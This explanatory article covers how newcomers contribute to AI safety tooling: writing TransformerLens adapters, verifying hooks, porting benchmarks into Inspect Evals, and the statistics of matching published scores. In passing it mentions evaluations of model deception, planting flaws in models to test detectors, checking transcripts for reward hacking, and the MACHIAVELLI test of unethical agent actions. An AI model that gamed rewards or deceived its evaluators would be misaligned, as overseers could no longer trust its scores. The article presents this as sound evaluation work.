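# Contributing to shared AI safety research tools as a first project for newcomers

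## What shared safety research tools are and why newcomers are pointed to them

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it consists of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These experiments need a good deal of software to load a model, feed it text, record what happens inside it or score its answers. Research groups share much of this software by publishing it, usually on the hosting site GitHub, where anyone can read the code, report a fault or propose a change. A few maintainers decide what enters a project's code and keep it working. Shared research tools are software that many research groups use for experiments and that its maintainers look after in public.

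Researchers and maintainers have pointed people new to safety research to this software as a place to begin. The tasks are mostly small, such as fixing a bug, writing a missing test, or making one more model work with an existing library. In *Fixing open issues in TransformerLens*, for example, Anthony Duong recounts spending the four-week project of a 2024 AI alignment course repairing known faults in the TransformerLens library. It was his first contribution to any open-source project.

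### Three kinds of tool

TransformerLens is a library that gives researchers access to the inside of a model. It is used for mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse engineer the algorithms a model learned in training. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Ordinary users never see these activations. TransformerLens adds hooks that let a researcher's own code read or change them while the model runs. For example, a researcher might suspect that a certain layer carries the name of a person mentioned in a sentence. She can save that layer's activations, insert them into a run on a different sentence, and see whether the model now answers with the name from the first sentence. The library supports more than 9,000 open models from over 50 families of architecture (the way a model's parts fit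 together).

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do research on his own. Good public tools existed for using and training models (he names Hugging Face and DeepSpeed), but he found very little for examining their internals and was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He modelled the library's core features on the interface of Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for this work. In an early version of the documentation, *Transformer Lens*, he says his main design aim was to keep the gap between an idea for an experiment and its result as short as possible. He also wanted people outside the large companies to be able to enter the field, since many open problems need only a small model and a notebook that runs in a web browser.

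So newcomers were part of the plan from the start, though Nanda was inviting them to do research *with* the library. A later maintainer, Bryce Meyer, invited them to work on the library's own code. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he suggested that people who wanted to get involved find code that no test covered and write a test for it. Meyer is a software engineer and wrote that he is not a researcher. Jonah Larson, who took over as primary maintainer in February 2026, describes a similar background in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). People can evidently contribute a great deal to such a tool without having done the research it supports.

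Researchers use evaluation software to test models. An evaluation consists of a dataset, a procedure for running the model and a scoring rule. Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It provides the parts that nearly every evaluation needs, including connections to different companies' models, closed-off environments where a model can run commands, and detailed logs of each run. The author of a new evaluation then writes only the parts specific to it. UK AISI released Inspect publicly in May 2024.

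Inspect Evals is a collection of finished evaluations written for the Inspect framework. One of them, Cybench, gives a model 40 professional-level security challenges, and another tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that before the collection existed, organisations tended to keep their versions of such tests to themselves and so repeated each other's work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and its *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated effort among the advantages. Eight months after the launch, the collection held more than 70 evaluations, according to Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*.

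People regularly confuse Inspect, the framework, with Inspect Evals, the collection. In *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, a former iOS developer who added an evaluation of moral reasoning mistook Inspect for a benchmarking service run by UK AISI. His code reviewer replied that Inspect and Inspect Evals are separate projects with separate teams, and conceded that the structure is "pretty confusing". UK AISI founded Inspect Evals in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research. According to its funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, Arcadia Impact managed the collection from January 2025 under a contract with UK AISI. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it, although the package page, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (UK AISI, 2026), still lists UK AISI as the author. The difference matters to newcomers because it determines who will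 review a proposed change and under what rules. Inspect Evals, for instance, now accepts code only from contributors its maintainers have approved in advance.

Safety researchers also train models, sometimes planting a flaw on purpose to see whether a detection method finds it. For this they largely use general machine learning software, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, which contains implementations of many published models and code for training them further. The *Transformers documentation* directs beginners to a list of "Good First Issues" and has a list of "Good Second Issues" for those who want something harder. TransformerLens also builds on this library. Older versions rewrote each model from scratch, but since version 3.0 it has offered a way to load models that wraps the Transformers implementation, so a fault in Transformers can affect an interpretability experiment.

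### How a change gets into the code

Most of these projects handle contributions in roughly the same way, and a very small change to TransformerLens is an example. The library has a setting that controls whether it puts a special marker in front of a text to show where it begins. A contributor with the user name degenfabian changed the default for Bloom, a family of open language models, so that the library now leaves the marker out unless the user asks for it.

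Work like this often begins with an issue, a public entry that describes a bug or a wanted change. Maintainers sort issues with labels, and they use "good first issue" for those they think a newcomer can resolve, meaning someone new to the project who may still be an experienced programmer. Meyer opened one of these himself, a request for tests of the settings that TransformerLens keeps for each model, which is listed as number 588 in Ecosyste.ms, an index of activity in open-source projects. Other labels grade the difficulty or name the type of fault. For example, a user's report that a Llama model did not work, also in Ecosyste.ms, is labeled as moderately complex and as an inaccurate implementation.

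The contributor edits a copy of the code and submits the proposed change as a pull request, which maintainers can inspect line by line. The Bloom change was pull request 775. In TransformerLens, nearly all pull requests go to a development branch, a version of the code separate from the one users install. Meyer introduced this branch because the online documentation kept describing features that users could not yet get.

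Automated tests then run on the submission. A unit test gives one small piece of code a known input and compares the output with the right answer. An integration test checks that several pieces work together, or that the code works with something outside the project, such as a model on another website. Meyer separated the two to make failures easier to trace. If every unit test passes but an integration test fails, the fault probably lies in how the pieces connect. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide asks for unit tests and documentation with any new feature. It recommends very small models for the tests because the machines that run them have no graphics processors, and even GPT-2, a small model by current standards, runs slowly on them. Hugging Face asks contributors to get all tests passing before they ask for anyone's attention.

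After the tests run, a maintainer reads the code, asks questions, and may request changes. The maintainer then either merges the pull request, which makes it part of the project, or closes it. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a person still has to decide whether they check the right thing and whether the change is a good idea.

A merged change reaches users with the next release, when the maintainers publish the accumulated changes under a new version number. TransformerLens follows a convention called semantic versioning. The last of the three numbers goes up for a bug fix and the middle one for a new feature. The first goes up when the maintainers remove something, which warns users that their own code may stop working. The Bloom change came out in version 2.9.0, which brought several models closer to their behaviour in Transformers, according to the notes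 in TransformerLens' *Releases*. The notes also list degenfabian as a first-time contributor. Degenfabian fixed a second Bloom fault in the same release, and by version 2.12.0 had moved on to extending the library's support for T5, another family of models.

### The argument for starting here

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, made a similar case for evaluations. In *Which evals resources would be good?* he called for a public list of open problems that would include "ready-to-go well-scoped problems for newcomers" as well as looser ones for doctoral students. He said he was copying what Nanda had done for interpretability. He also recommended that people considering a career in evaluations write worked examples for Inspect to find out whether the field suited them.

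The list soon followed. Its announcement, *100 concrete projects and open problems in evals*, credits more than 20 experts with contributions. The list, *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, includes some projects that a newcomer could finish in days or weeks. Readers may start without asking permission, and they may write to the experts named in it, though the experts "might not have the time to answer". One suggested project is to port more evaluations into Inspect, and the list names several benchmarks that Inspect still lacked. Porting means re-implementing an existing evaluation or method in a shared framework.

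Neither Hobbhahn nor the maintainers set out the reasoning step by step. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Experienced supervisors are scarce, so many people who want to enter safety research cannot get much of a senior researcher's time.
2. Tooling tasks have clear specifications. A specification is the statement of what a finished task must do and how that will be checked.
3. Clear specifications reduce the amount of supervision that a task needs.
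4. The results are useful to safety research.
5. The contributor learns something that research needs.

If all five are true, a newcomer who repairs tools does useful work and gets training from it, and this demands little of anyone senior. If the fourth is false, the work is at best an exercise. If the fifth is false, the work may still be a decent way to help, but a poor way into research.

The support for these premises is uneven. Hobbhahn's evidence that supervisors are scarce comes mostly from his own experience. He had begun a practical guide to building evaluations but had no time to write the details, and he could offer a collaborator only high-level guidance. His account is believable, and many senior people would probably report the same, but it doesn't measure how scarce supervisors are.

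Contributors support the claim about specifications. Jay Chooi, quoted in Arcadia Impact's funding appeal, found each benchmark "clearly scoped". The former iOS developer also described his task as writing to a spec. But the specification is not always complete when contributors start. In the volunteer groups that Abbas and colleagues organised, contributors first had to plan the evaluation's scope, method, scoring and verification, and a project manager reviewed the plan before they wrote any code.

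That review is also a form of supervision, which complicates the third premise. A port may need several hours of a maintainer's time even if it needs none of a senior safety researcher's, and maintainers can be scarce too. When Meyer took over TransformerLens, many pull requests had been waiting a long time for any reply.

Hobbhahn and Nanda both directed grant money to Inspect Evals, and Nanda said he did so because good open-source tooling is often neglected. Their grants show confidence in the tool and its paid maintainers, but they don't show how much a newcomer's repair adds to it.

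The premise about learning looks the least secure. Duong reported that reviewers of his later pull requests to Inspect Evals made good suggestions that helped him learn. But the iOS developer thought the work was closer to his old job than anything else he had tried while changing careers, which made it a good fit but suggests he was largely using skills he already had. In his list of projects, Hobbhahn recommends improving an existing evaluation, by reading through its questions and noting what is wrong with them, as a way to build intuitions about design. He thinks the fastest way to demonstrate competence may be a project he rates as hard: taking a capability that a company's safety policy describes only in the abstract, deciding exactly what to measure, and building the test. In his entry on porting evaluations, he claims no comparable benefit.

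This suggests that the second and fifth premises are in tension. Research judgment is skill in choosing questions, designing tests that can settle them, and interpreting unexpected results. The more completely someone else has specified a task, the fewer of those decisions the newcomer makes.

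## Interpretability libraries: adding a model and checking that it matches the original

Adding a model to TransformerLens is more clearly specified than most tasks open to newcomers, because the new code has to produce the same output as the working version in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Code that meets this standard can still give researchers wrong data, because the final output can match even when the intermediate activations are mislabeled.

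### What a hook does

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers, often called blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both parts add their results to these lists, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts each list into scores called logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

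Researchers can read a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, from a file at any time, but activations exist only while the model runs. Each hook is attached to one named point in the calculation, where the library passes the current activation to a function the researcher wrote. If the function returns a different activation, the model uses that one instead.

In TransformerLens, `blocks.5.hook_out` refers to the residual stream as it leaves the sixth block, since numbering starts at zero. Its older name was `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the old names were uniform across architectures, while the current ones follow each model's own structure, and the old names still work as aliases. A researcher who uses one of these names trusts that someone attached it to the right place in the model.

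### Writing an adapter

TransformerLens used to rewrite every model, so any difference from Hugging Face's version was a possible bug, and support for new models lagged behind the field. It now wraps Hugging Face's code with TransformerBridge. Each architecture needs an adapter, a Python class that maps the architecture's parts to TransformerLens' names. Larson announced 48 architectures at the release in April 2026, compared with roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0, and the number has since passed 50. Each adapter serves a whole family, so this small number of adapters covers thousands of models. A separate compatibility table shows which models have passed end-to-end verification.

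The TransformerLens maintainers describe how to add a model in their *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*. The contributor first reads the two files that define the model in the Transformers library and notes the order of operations, where the model normalises its numbers (rescales them to a standard size), and what each part is called. The guide calls writing code before understanding the architecture "the single biggest time-waster". The contributor then picks the most similar existing adapter and lists every way the new model differs from it.

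The contributor next maps TransformerLens' names for the model's parts to the names Hugging Face uses. An attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a query from one token with keys from other tokens, and uses the result to set how much of their values to copy. In a model like Llama, the adapter maps `q`, TransformerLens' name for the queries, to `q_proj`, and `ln_final`, the last normalisation, to `model.norm`. Another model may call the last normalisation `model.final_layernorm`, so the contributor has to look up the name each time. TransformerLens' contributing guide calls adapter work "mostly bookkeeping", which seems fair for this step.

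Hugging Face's code loads the weights, so the adapter only has to specify how to rearrange them. For a model with lists of 768 numbers and 12 heads of 64 numbers each, Hugging Face might store the query weights as a single 768 × 768 table, while TransformerLens uses 12 tables of 768 × 64. Some models store queries, keys and values together. CodeGen, a family of models for writing code, puts the values before the keys, so an adapter written for the usual order would produce tables of the right size with the wrong contents.

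The contributor must also register the adapter, or the library will not find it. The documentation is slightly inconsistent about where to do this, since the creation guide lists three files to update and the fuller contributing guide in TransformerLens' repository lists four places. An automated test in the project compares the lists of supported architectures and reports which one lacks the new entry.

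A newcomer can use an adapter without the maintainers' approval, for example while a pull request is pending. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* describes how to keep the adapter in a separate package, which the library finds when it starts loading a model. Other researchers have to know that the package exists to use it.

### Running the checks

A program called `verify_models` runs the Hugging Face model and the adapted version side by side. Some faults appear only at certain sizes, so the maintainers recommend testing up to five variants of the model, none larger than 7 billion parameters. The program has four phases for a text model.

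| Phase | What it checks | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The output matches Hugging Face's | 100% |
| 2 | Hooks fire, and gradients (measures of how a small change in an activation affects the output) pass through | 75%, with matching logits and loss |
| 3 | The model still works after optional changes to its weights | 75%, with matching logits and loss |
| 4 | The model generates coherent text | 50%, but a lower score only adds a note |

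Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In the contributing guide, the maintainers advise reading the scores as well as the verdict, since a model can pass even when its adapter contains a bug. One such bug involves the marker for the start of a text. According to the settings file for Cohere's models, the tokenizer (the code that cuts text into tokens) does not add this marker, but it actually does, so a contributor who trusts the file will set the adapter wrongly. To catch this, the maintainers recommend tokenizing the word "hello" and looking at the first token.

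The program also requires a model to have the structure of a transformer, so it does not yet handle Mamba models, which are built differently. For those, the project relies on 81 separate integration tests, according to the overview in TransformerLens' repository.

Then the contributor writes tests that will stay in the repository. An integration test loads a small real model and compares its logits with Hugging Face's. Unit tests check the choices written into the adapter without loading weights. TransformerLens' *Architecture Unit Test Suite Guide* allows a unit test only if a realistic bug in this adapter would make it fail and no other test would catch that bug. For example, it rules out a test that a setting equals "RMS" when the adapter sets it to "RMS" one line away, because that test fails only when somebody deliberately edits that line. It also rules out tests of another library's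 code. CodeGen's unusual order is worth testing, because someone copying from another adapter could easily get it wrong.

### Telling a bug from rounding

A correctly added model may not produce exactly the same numbers as the original, because computers round, and adding numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, the largest difference in a single run at 32-bit precision is typically below 0.00005, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. At the coarser 16-bit precision that many models use, differences of up to 0.01 are normal.

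Small bugs can go unnoticed among these differences. If the adapter uses a slightly wrong constant in a normalisation step, the logits may be off by only 0.0002, which looks like rounding error. The maintainers suggest running both versions again at 64-bit precision. A 0.0002 difference caused by rounding would shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, to roughly 0.000000000002, while one caused by a wrong constant would stay at 0.0002.

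To locate a bug, the contributor compares the two versions' activations from the start of the model until they first disagree. The guide lists common causes by symptom. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output does not, the adapter probably has the wrong number of key and value heads. If the first activations differ, the original model may, like Gemma, multiply them by a constant that the adapter left out.

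No single threshold suits every model. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of several sub-networks, called experts, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and change the output a lot. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests of one such model, Mixtral, at half precision, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. A contributor who applied the strict threshold there would mistake rounding error for a bug.

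### Choosing which output to compare

The contributor also has to decide which numbers must match. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and the original model gives them logits of (2, 1, 0). A new implementation subtracts the mean, which is 1, and gives (1, 0, −1). Every logit is off by 1, which is ten thousand times a difference that would already be suspicious, so a test on raw logits fails.

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For the original, the results are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, with a total of 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For the new version, the results are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, with a total of 4.086, which gives the same probabilities. Subtracting a constant from every logit divides each result and the total by the same factor, which cancels. The two models therefore make identical predictions,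 and a test that compares their probabilities passes.

TransformerLens does this to real models. Its older loader centred the logits by default, but since version 3.0 users have had to turn centring on by enabling compatibility mode. Centring helps with logit attribution, which measures how much each part of the model raised or lowered a particular token's score. TransformerLens' guide *compatibility mode* recommends the processed weights for that analysis and the unprocessed ones for comparisons with Hugging Face. So (1, 0, −1) is correct in compatibility mode but a fault in the default mode, where the logits are documented to match Hugging Face's.

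A test that compares probabilities can miss large errors in the logits of unlikely tokens. Suppose the logits of two tokens should be (10, 0), but an adapter gives (10, −2). The second token's probability falls only from about 0.000045 to 0.000006, which would pass a threshold of 0.0001. Comparing log probabilities avoids both problems, because centring does not affect log probabilities and the second token's log probability is off by about 2.

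### When the output matches and a hook is wrong

None of these comparisons shows that a hook returns the value its name describes. TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's own code, so an adapter can attach a hook name to the wrong place without changing the model's output.

The adapter for OLMo 2, a family of open models, could not use TransformerLens's default location for `hook_resid_mid`, the residual stream after attention. Most recent models normalise the residual stream just before attention and again just before the MLP, so TransformerLens reads `hook_resid_mid` from the input to the second normalisation. OLMo 2 instead normalises the outputs of attention and the MLP before adding each to the stream, so the input to its second normalisation is the raw MLP output.

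In this made-up example, one number stands for each list. The stream enters a block at 5, and attention adds 2 to make 7. The MLP calculates 30 from the 7, normalisation shrinks the 30 to 1, and the stream leaves the block at 8. `hook_resid_mid` should return 7, but with the default setting it would return 30. The logits would still match perfectly, because the stream leaves at 8 in either case. Testing the activation's shape wouldn't catch the error either, because the right and wrong lists have the same length.

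The adapter avoids the fault by pointing the name at the input to the MLP. In *Add Olmo2 architecture adapter tests*, the user RecreationalMath proposed 32 unit tests for the adapter, including one that fails if the name goes back to the default place. The tests run in seconds on an ordinary processor, but only someone who understood OLMo 2's design would have known to write that one. Hugging Face's code returns the residual stream only between blocks, so it provides no value from the middle of a block to compare against. A contributor who knows the design could still check that the hook's value equals the block's input plus what attention added. In the example, that sum is 5 + 2 = 7, so the hook's value of 30 is wrong.

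The documentation has a similar ambiguity. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the output of attention alone. In the example these would be 7 and 2. This may only be a slip in the text, but the shape test that the page cites could not distinguish the two. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* also describes deliberate exceptions. In compatibility mode, the old names for the inputs to attention and the MLP refer to the stream before normalisation, except in models like OLMo 2, where they refer to the stream after attention. Someone who ran the same analysis on Llama and OLMo 2 could therefore compare different quantities under one name.

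### Other work on the library

Other tasks on the project's issue list vary in how precisely they are defined. The labeled examples are from 2024, around version 2.7, and appear in Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*.

Bug reports usually make clear what should happen. A user called chanind reported that backward hooks, which read gradients, had stopped working in version 2.0.0, and also submitted the fix. Meyer reported that the library's version of Qwen was "too inaccurate", and the goal was equally clear because the model had to match Hugging Face's version. That report was still labeled as high complexity and needing investigation, because nobody yet knew the cause, so a contributor would know when the work was finished but very little about how to do it.

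The label for newcomers also covered quite different tasks. Meyer gave it to a request for a warning when someone tries to load T5 with a class that can't handle it, a change that the title alone nearly specifies. He also gave it to the request for unit tests of model configurations, which Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* shows still open after five months, with a single comment. A newcomer would first have had to work out which settings could plausibly go wrong, since the current guide tells people to delete tests that simply check that each setting has its expected value.

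The requirements for tests have since become clearer. RecreationalMath was working from a shared issue with a checkbox for each architecture, and had already submitted test files for four other adapters. All four contained a check that is unnecessary under the new guide, so RecreationalMath left it out of the fifth and promised to remove it from the rest. Older code also needs tests. In May 2026, tests covered 66% of the 827 statements in the old loader's main file, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), and the maintainers have switched off its broadest tests because of a technical conflict. But they plan to remove that loader in the next major version, so new tests for it may not be useful for long.

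Documentation is harder to check. One user asked for an explanation of how activation names map onto the parts of a transformer, and the request was still open about three months later. The project automatically runs the code examples in its documentation, which can catch examples that no longer work but not wrong explanations, as the double entry for `attn.hook_out` suggests. HenryCai11 proposed and, after some discussion, wrote a demonstration of Patchscopes, a technique that inserts an activation into a second prompt so that the model puts the activation's content into words. Automated tests can confirm that a demonstration runs, but a person has to judge whether it explains the technique.

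It is often unclear whether the library should have a new feature at all. In 2024, joelburget added an option to load only the first few layers of a model, which came out in version 2.5.0. The feature is easy to specify and test, and nothing was wrong with the original code, but the new loader in version 3.0 dropped it. Larson asked anyone who had relied on it to describe their use.

Adapters are easier to specify than most of this work, which also makes them easier to automate. In April 2026, Larson announced that he was building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft them, and that he might eventually automate their creation entirely. TransformerLens' repository now contains instructions for coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little human input) and a command that starts the process for a given model. A newcomer who takes on an adapter today may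 therefore contribute more by checking what its hooks mean than by writing the mapping.

### SAELens, Neuronpedia and nnsight

Mistakes in hooks also affect the tools that rely on them. SAELens is a library for sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break an activation down into features, each ideally with a meaning a person can recognise. TransformerLens removed its own sparse autoencoder code in version 2.0, and SAELens took over that work. Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing such features. One of its pages describes a feature of GPT-2 and names the hook it came from, `blocks.3.hook_resid_pre`. If that name referred to a different place in the model, the autoencoder would receive activations it wasn't trained on, and the feature's description would no longer apply.

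These projects offer some tasks that have a reference result and others that don't. Code that loads a published autoencoder into SAELens can be checked, because the same activation must produce the same feature values as before. A description of a feature has no reference result to match. Neuronpedia's page for the GPT-2 feature shows two descriptions written by AI models, "phrases related to release notes or documentation" and "references to 'release notes.'" The first is broader, and choosing between them requires looking at the texts that activate the feature and trying new ones.

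The nnsight library also lets researchers read and change activations, but it uses each model's own names for its parts. Contributors therefore have less mapping to write and fewer shared names to get wrong, but researchers have to know how each model is laid out. Someone comparing Llama and OLMo 2, for example, still has to notice where each model applies normalisation.

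## Evaluation frameworks: porting a benchmark and matching its published scores

A contributor who writes a TransformerLens adapter can run the original model and compare its numbers with the adapter's to four or five decimal places. Someone who ports a benchmark (a published evaluation that researchers use to compare models) often has only a paper's score to check against. That score depends partly on chance, so neither a match nor a mismatch shows for certain whether the port is correct.

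Inspect Evals accepted ports as code until May 2026, and its instructions from that period describe the work in detail.

### Choosing a benchmark and planning the port

According to Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, a suitable benchmark has a paper or a widely used dataset, data that others can obtain, and at least one set of published results. The maintainers say in the *Technical Contribution Guide* that they may turn down a benchmark with no results for any frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). They prefer benchmarks in which a model uses tools over several steps, but advise new contributors to start with plain questions and answers.

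Volunteers in the project's organised groups then wrote a plan for the port. Abbas and colleagues required this Benchmark Development Plan so that contributors would not depart from the original while coding. The methodology guide lists the questions contributors had to answer at this stage, including which part of the dataset to use, how the prompts are worded, whether they contain solved examples, how individual scores combine into a total, and how many times to run each question.

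The guide also has contributors consider what score a model would get by guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. If a strong model scored 26% on the finished port, the contributor would have good reason to suspect the code before the model.

Contributors found answers to only some of these questions in the papers, and looked for the rest in the original code or decided for themselves. The maintainers recommended keeping a log of each decision, the reason for it and its likely effect on the results. Contributors also planned a check for each part of the port, such as comparing the number of benchmark questions with the number in the paper.

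### Building and testing the parts

In its guide to Inspect, UK AISI calls an evaluation a task, which a contributor builds from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The code that loads the dataset turns each record into a question with its correct answer. A contributor can easily make a mistake here, such as loading the practice questions instead of the test questions.

The solver runs the model. For a simple benchmark, it sends the question and collects the reply. For an agentic benchmark, in which the model works towards a goal over many steps, the solver also gives the model tools and stops the run at some limit.

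The scorer compares the model's reply with the correct answer. If the correct answer is B and the model replies "The answer is B", a scorer that reads only the first letter finds a T and marks the reply wrong. *ReconBench* (Amanfu, 2026) reports a related problem in replicating a biology benchmark in Inspect, where the main failure came from a mismatch in the format of the extracted answers rather than weak reasoning. For right-or-wrong questions, Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* requires reporting at least the share of correct answers and its standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance.

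Contributors wrote unit tests for these parts, using a stand-in model with fixed replies so that the tests gave the same result every time. They then ran about five questions through a cheap real model to see whether the parts worked together.

After that, somebody had to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model received and did. A broken tool and a weak model can both produce a score of zero, and a reader can usually tell from the transcript which one caused it. Abbas and colleagues had contributors check that a frontier model or a person could complete the tasks. They also looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets the points without doing the task as intended.

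### Matching the published score

Abbas and colleagues required a port's results to fall within 5% of the reference. Contributors ran the full dataset when they could afford to, and otherwise ran a random subset, capped at $100 or 10 to 20% of the data.

The rule does not specify whether 5% means five percentage points or 5% of the reference score. If the reference score is 60%, the first reading allows scores from 55% to 65%, and the second only from 57% to 63%. The calculations below use percentage points and treat the reference score as exact, which favors the rule.

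Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong test as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. With a true score of 60% and 100 questions, that is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or 4.9 points. The edge of the band is therefore only about one standard error away. On the usual bell-curve approximation, a perfectly correct port lands outside the band about 31% of the time. (Counting in whole questions, the figure is nearer 26% if a gap of exactly 5 points still passes.)

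Now suppose a fault raises the port's true score to 65%. About half of its results will fall below 65%, and nearly all of those will be inside the band, so the faulty port will pass about 48% of the time.

| Questions | True score of the port | Chance of landing within 5 points of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% (correct) | 69% |
| 100 | 65% | 48% |
| 100 | 68% | 26% |
| 600 | 60% (correct) | 99% |
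| 600 | 65% | 50% |
| 600 | 68% | 6% |

With a large enough sample, a rule that accepts any score within 5 points of the published one can work well for finding large faults. At 600 questions the standard error is 2 points, so a correct port fails only about 1% of the time and a port that is 8 points off rarely passes. A port that is exactly 5 points off passes half the time however many questions are used, because its true score lies on the edge of the accepted range.

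The cost cap makes this difficult. A subset of 10 to 20% contains 600 questions only if the whole benchmark has at least 3,000. A later version of the Inspect Evals workflow, from April 2026, sets a lower limit: the entire dataset or $5 of computing per model, whichever is cheaper. On scBench, a biology benchmark discussed below, one task cost about 12 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so $5 would buy about 42 tasks. The standard error at a score of 60% would be 7.6 percentage points.

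Related questions increase the standard error. The mathematics test MGSM asks the same questions in several languages, and a model that fails one in English will often fail it in Spanish too. When Miller accounted for this, MGSM's standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. A contributor who draws 600 such questions therefore gets much less information than 600 independent questions would give.

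A port could still be accepted if its results fell outside the band, but the contributor had to investigate them. Abbas and colleagues say this happened fairly often, because benchmark authors had not published exact settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get steadier results. In one of his hypothetical examples, a model gets a true-or-false question right with a probability somewhere between one third and 1, depending on the question, and averages 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question above one half right and every question below it wrong, and its average rises to 75%. In this example, a port that changed only the temperature would score about 8 points too high, which is outside the 5-point band.

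### Comparing question by question

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Prediction noise arises because the model may answer the same question differently on another run.

Much of the trouble with small subsets is data noise, since a contributor who draws 100 questions may happen to draw easy ones. If the original results are available for each question, the contributor can correct for this by looking up the original score on the same 100 questions. If that score was 64%, compared with 60% overall, 64% is the number to match.

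The contributor can also subtract one result from the other on each question. Abbas and colleagues describe this paired analysis as a way to compare two models, and it works equally well for one model run on two versions of a benchmark. If a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly in the original (60%) and 110 in the port (55%), the scores differ by 5 points. Compared as separate totals, that difference has a standard error of 4.9 points, so chance could easily explain it.

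Comparing the results question by question may lead to a different conclusion. Suppose the two versions agree on 190 questions and the original is right on all of the other ten. The standard error of the difference is only 1.5 points, and ten disagreements would hardly ever all favor the same version by chance. The port almost certainly has a fault, even though it passes the 5% rule, and the contributor knows which ten transcripts to read. If the two versions instead disagree on 50 questions, with the original right on 30 and the port on 20, the standard error is 3.5 points and the gap may well be due to chance.

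Repeated runs reduce the remaining prediction noise. Wang calculated how large a difference between two models must be to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when scores are about 50%. The difference must be 11 points if only totals are compared and 8 points in a paired comparison. Pairing and averaging over many runs lowers the threshold to 2 to 4 points.

Miller's sample-size formula gives a rough idea of what a port would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias, both versions would have to answer about 1,050 questions once, or about 105 questions ten times each. This assumes that difficulty is spread evenly across the questions and that the fault affects all of them alike. Both options require the same number of answers and so cost roughly the same, but repetition makes the check possible on small benchmarks.

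A contributor could also find out in advance how much disagreement to expect. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such statistics, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. Similarly, a contributor porting a benchmark could run the original implementation twice and set the tolerance from the result, which seems better founded than using 5% for every benchmark.

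### MACHIAVELLI: a rule the paper left out

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark tests whether models act unethically in pursuit of a goal. The model plays text adventures with instructions to unlock achievements, and it picks each action from a numbered list. The benchmark counts achievements and records harmful acts such as killing, stealing and spying. The original software covers 134 games, although its paper reports results for only some of them. The port runs 30 games.

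The contributor who ported the benchmark learned two details of the method only while writing the code. The paper briefly mentions the first, which is that the model receives only the current scene, not the earlier story. The second is that the software picks an action at random if the model's reply contains no valid choice number, a rule the contributor could not find in the paper.

The random choice can change the scores a lot. MACHIAVELLI scales them so that an agent choosing at random gets 100, and lower scores for harmful acts are better. A model that often answers in the wrong format will therefore score closer to 100, regardless of its ethics. This was a practical concern because Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always began its answers with a statement that it needed to think carefully, although the instructions asked for only a number.

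For the Claude models, the contributor used Inspect's built-in handling of multiple-choice questions, which differs slightly from the original procedure. The port also had to treat missing scores differently, because the original counted a missing entry as zero, while Inspect could average runs only if they all reported the same set of entries. Most of the bugs came from the original code, which rarely specified what type of data each function expected. The contributor had Claude infer the types from the game files.

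The results appear in Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, a June 2026 listing that links to code in the contributor's own repository. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92 for violations, Haiku 95 and a small Qwen model 93. The multiple-choice setting is listed only for the two Claude models, so the Qwen score may reflect a different way of reading answers. The contributor ran each game once per model, and the listing gives no standard errors.

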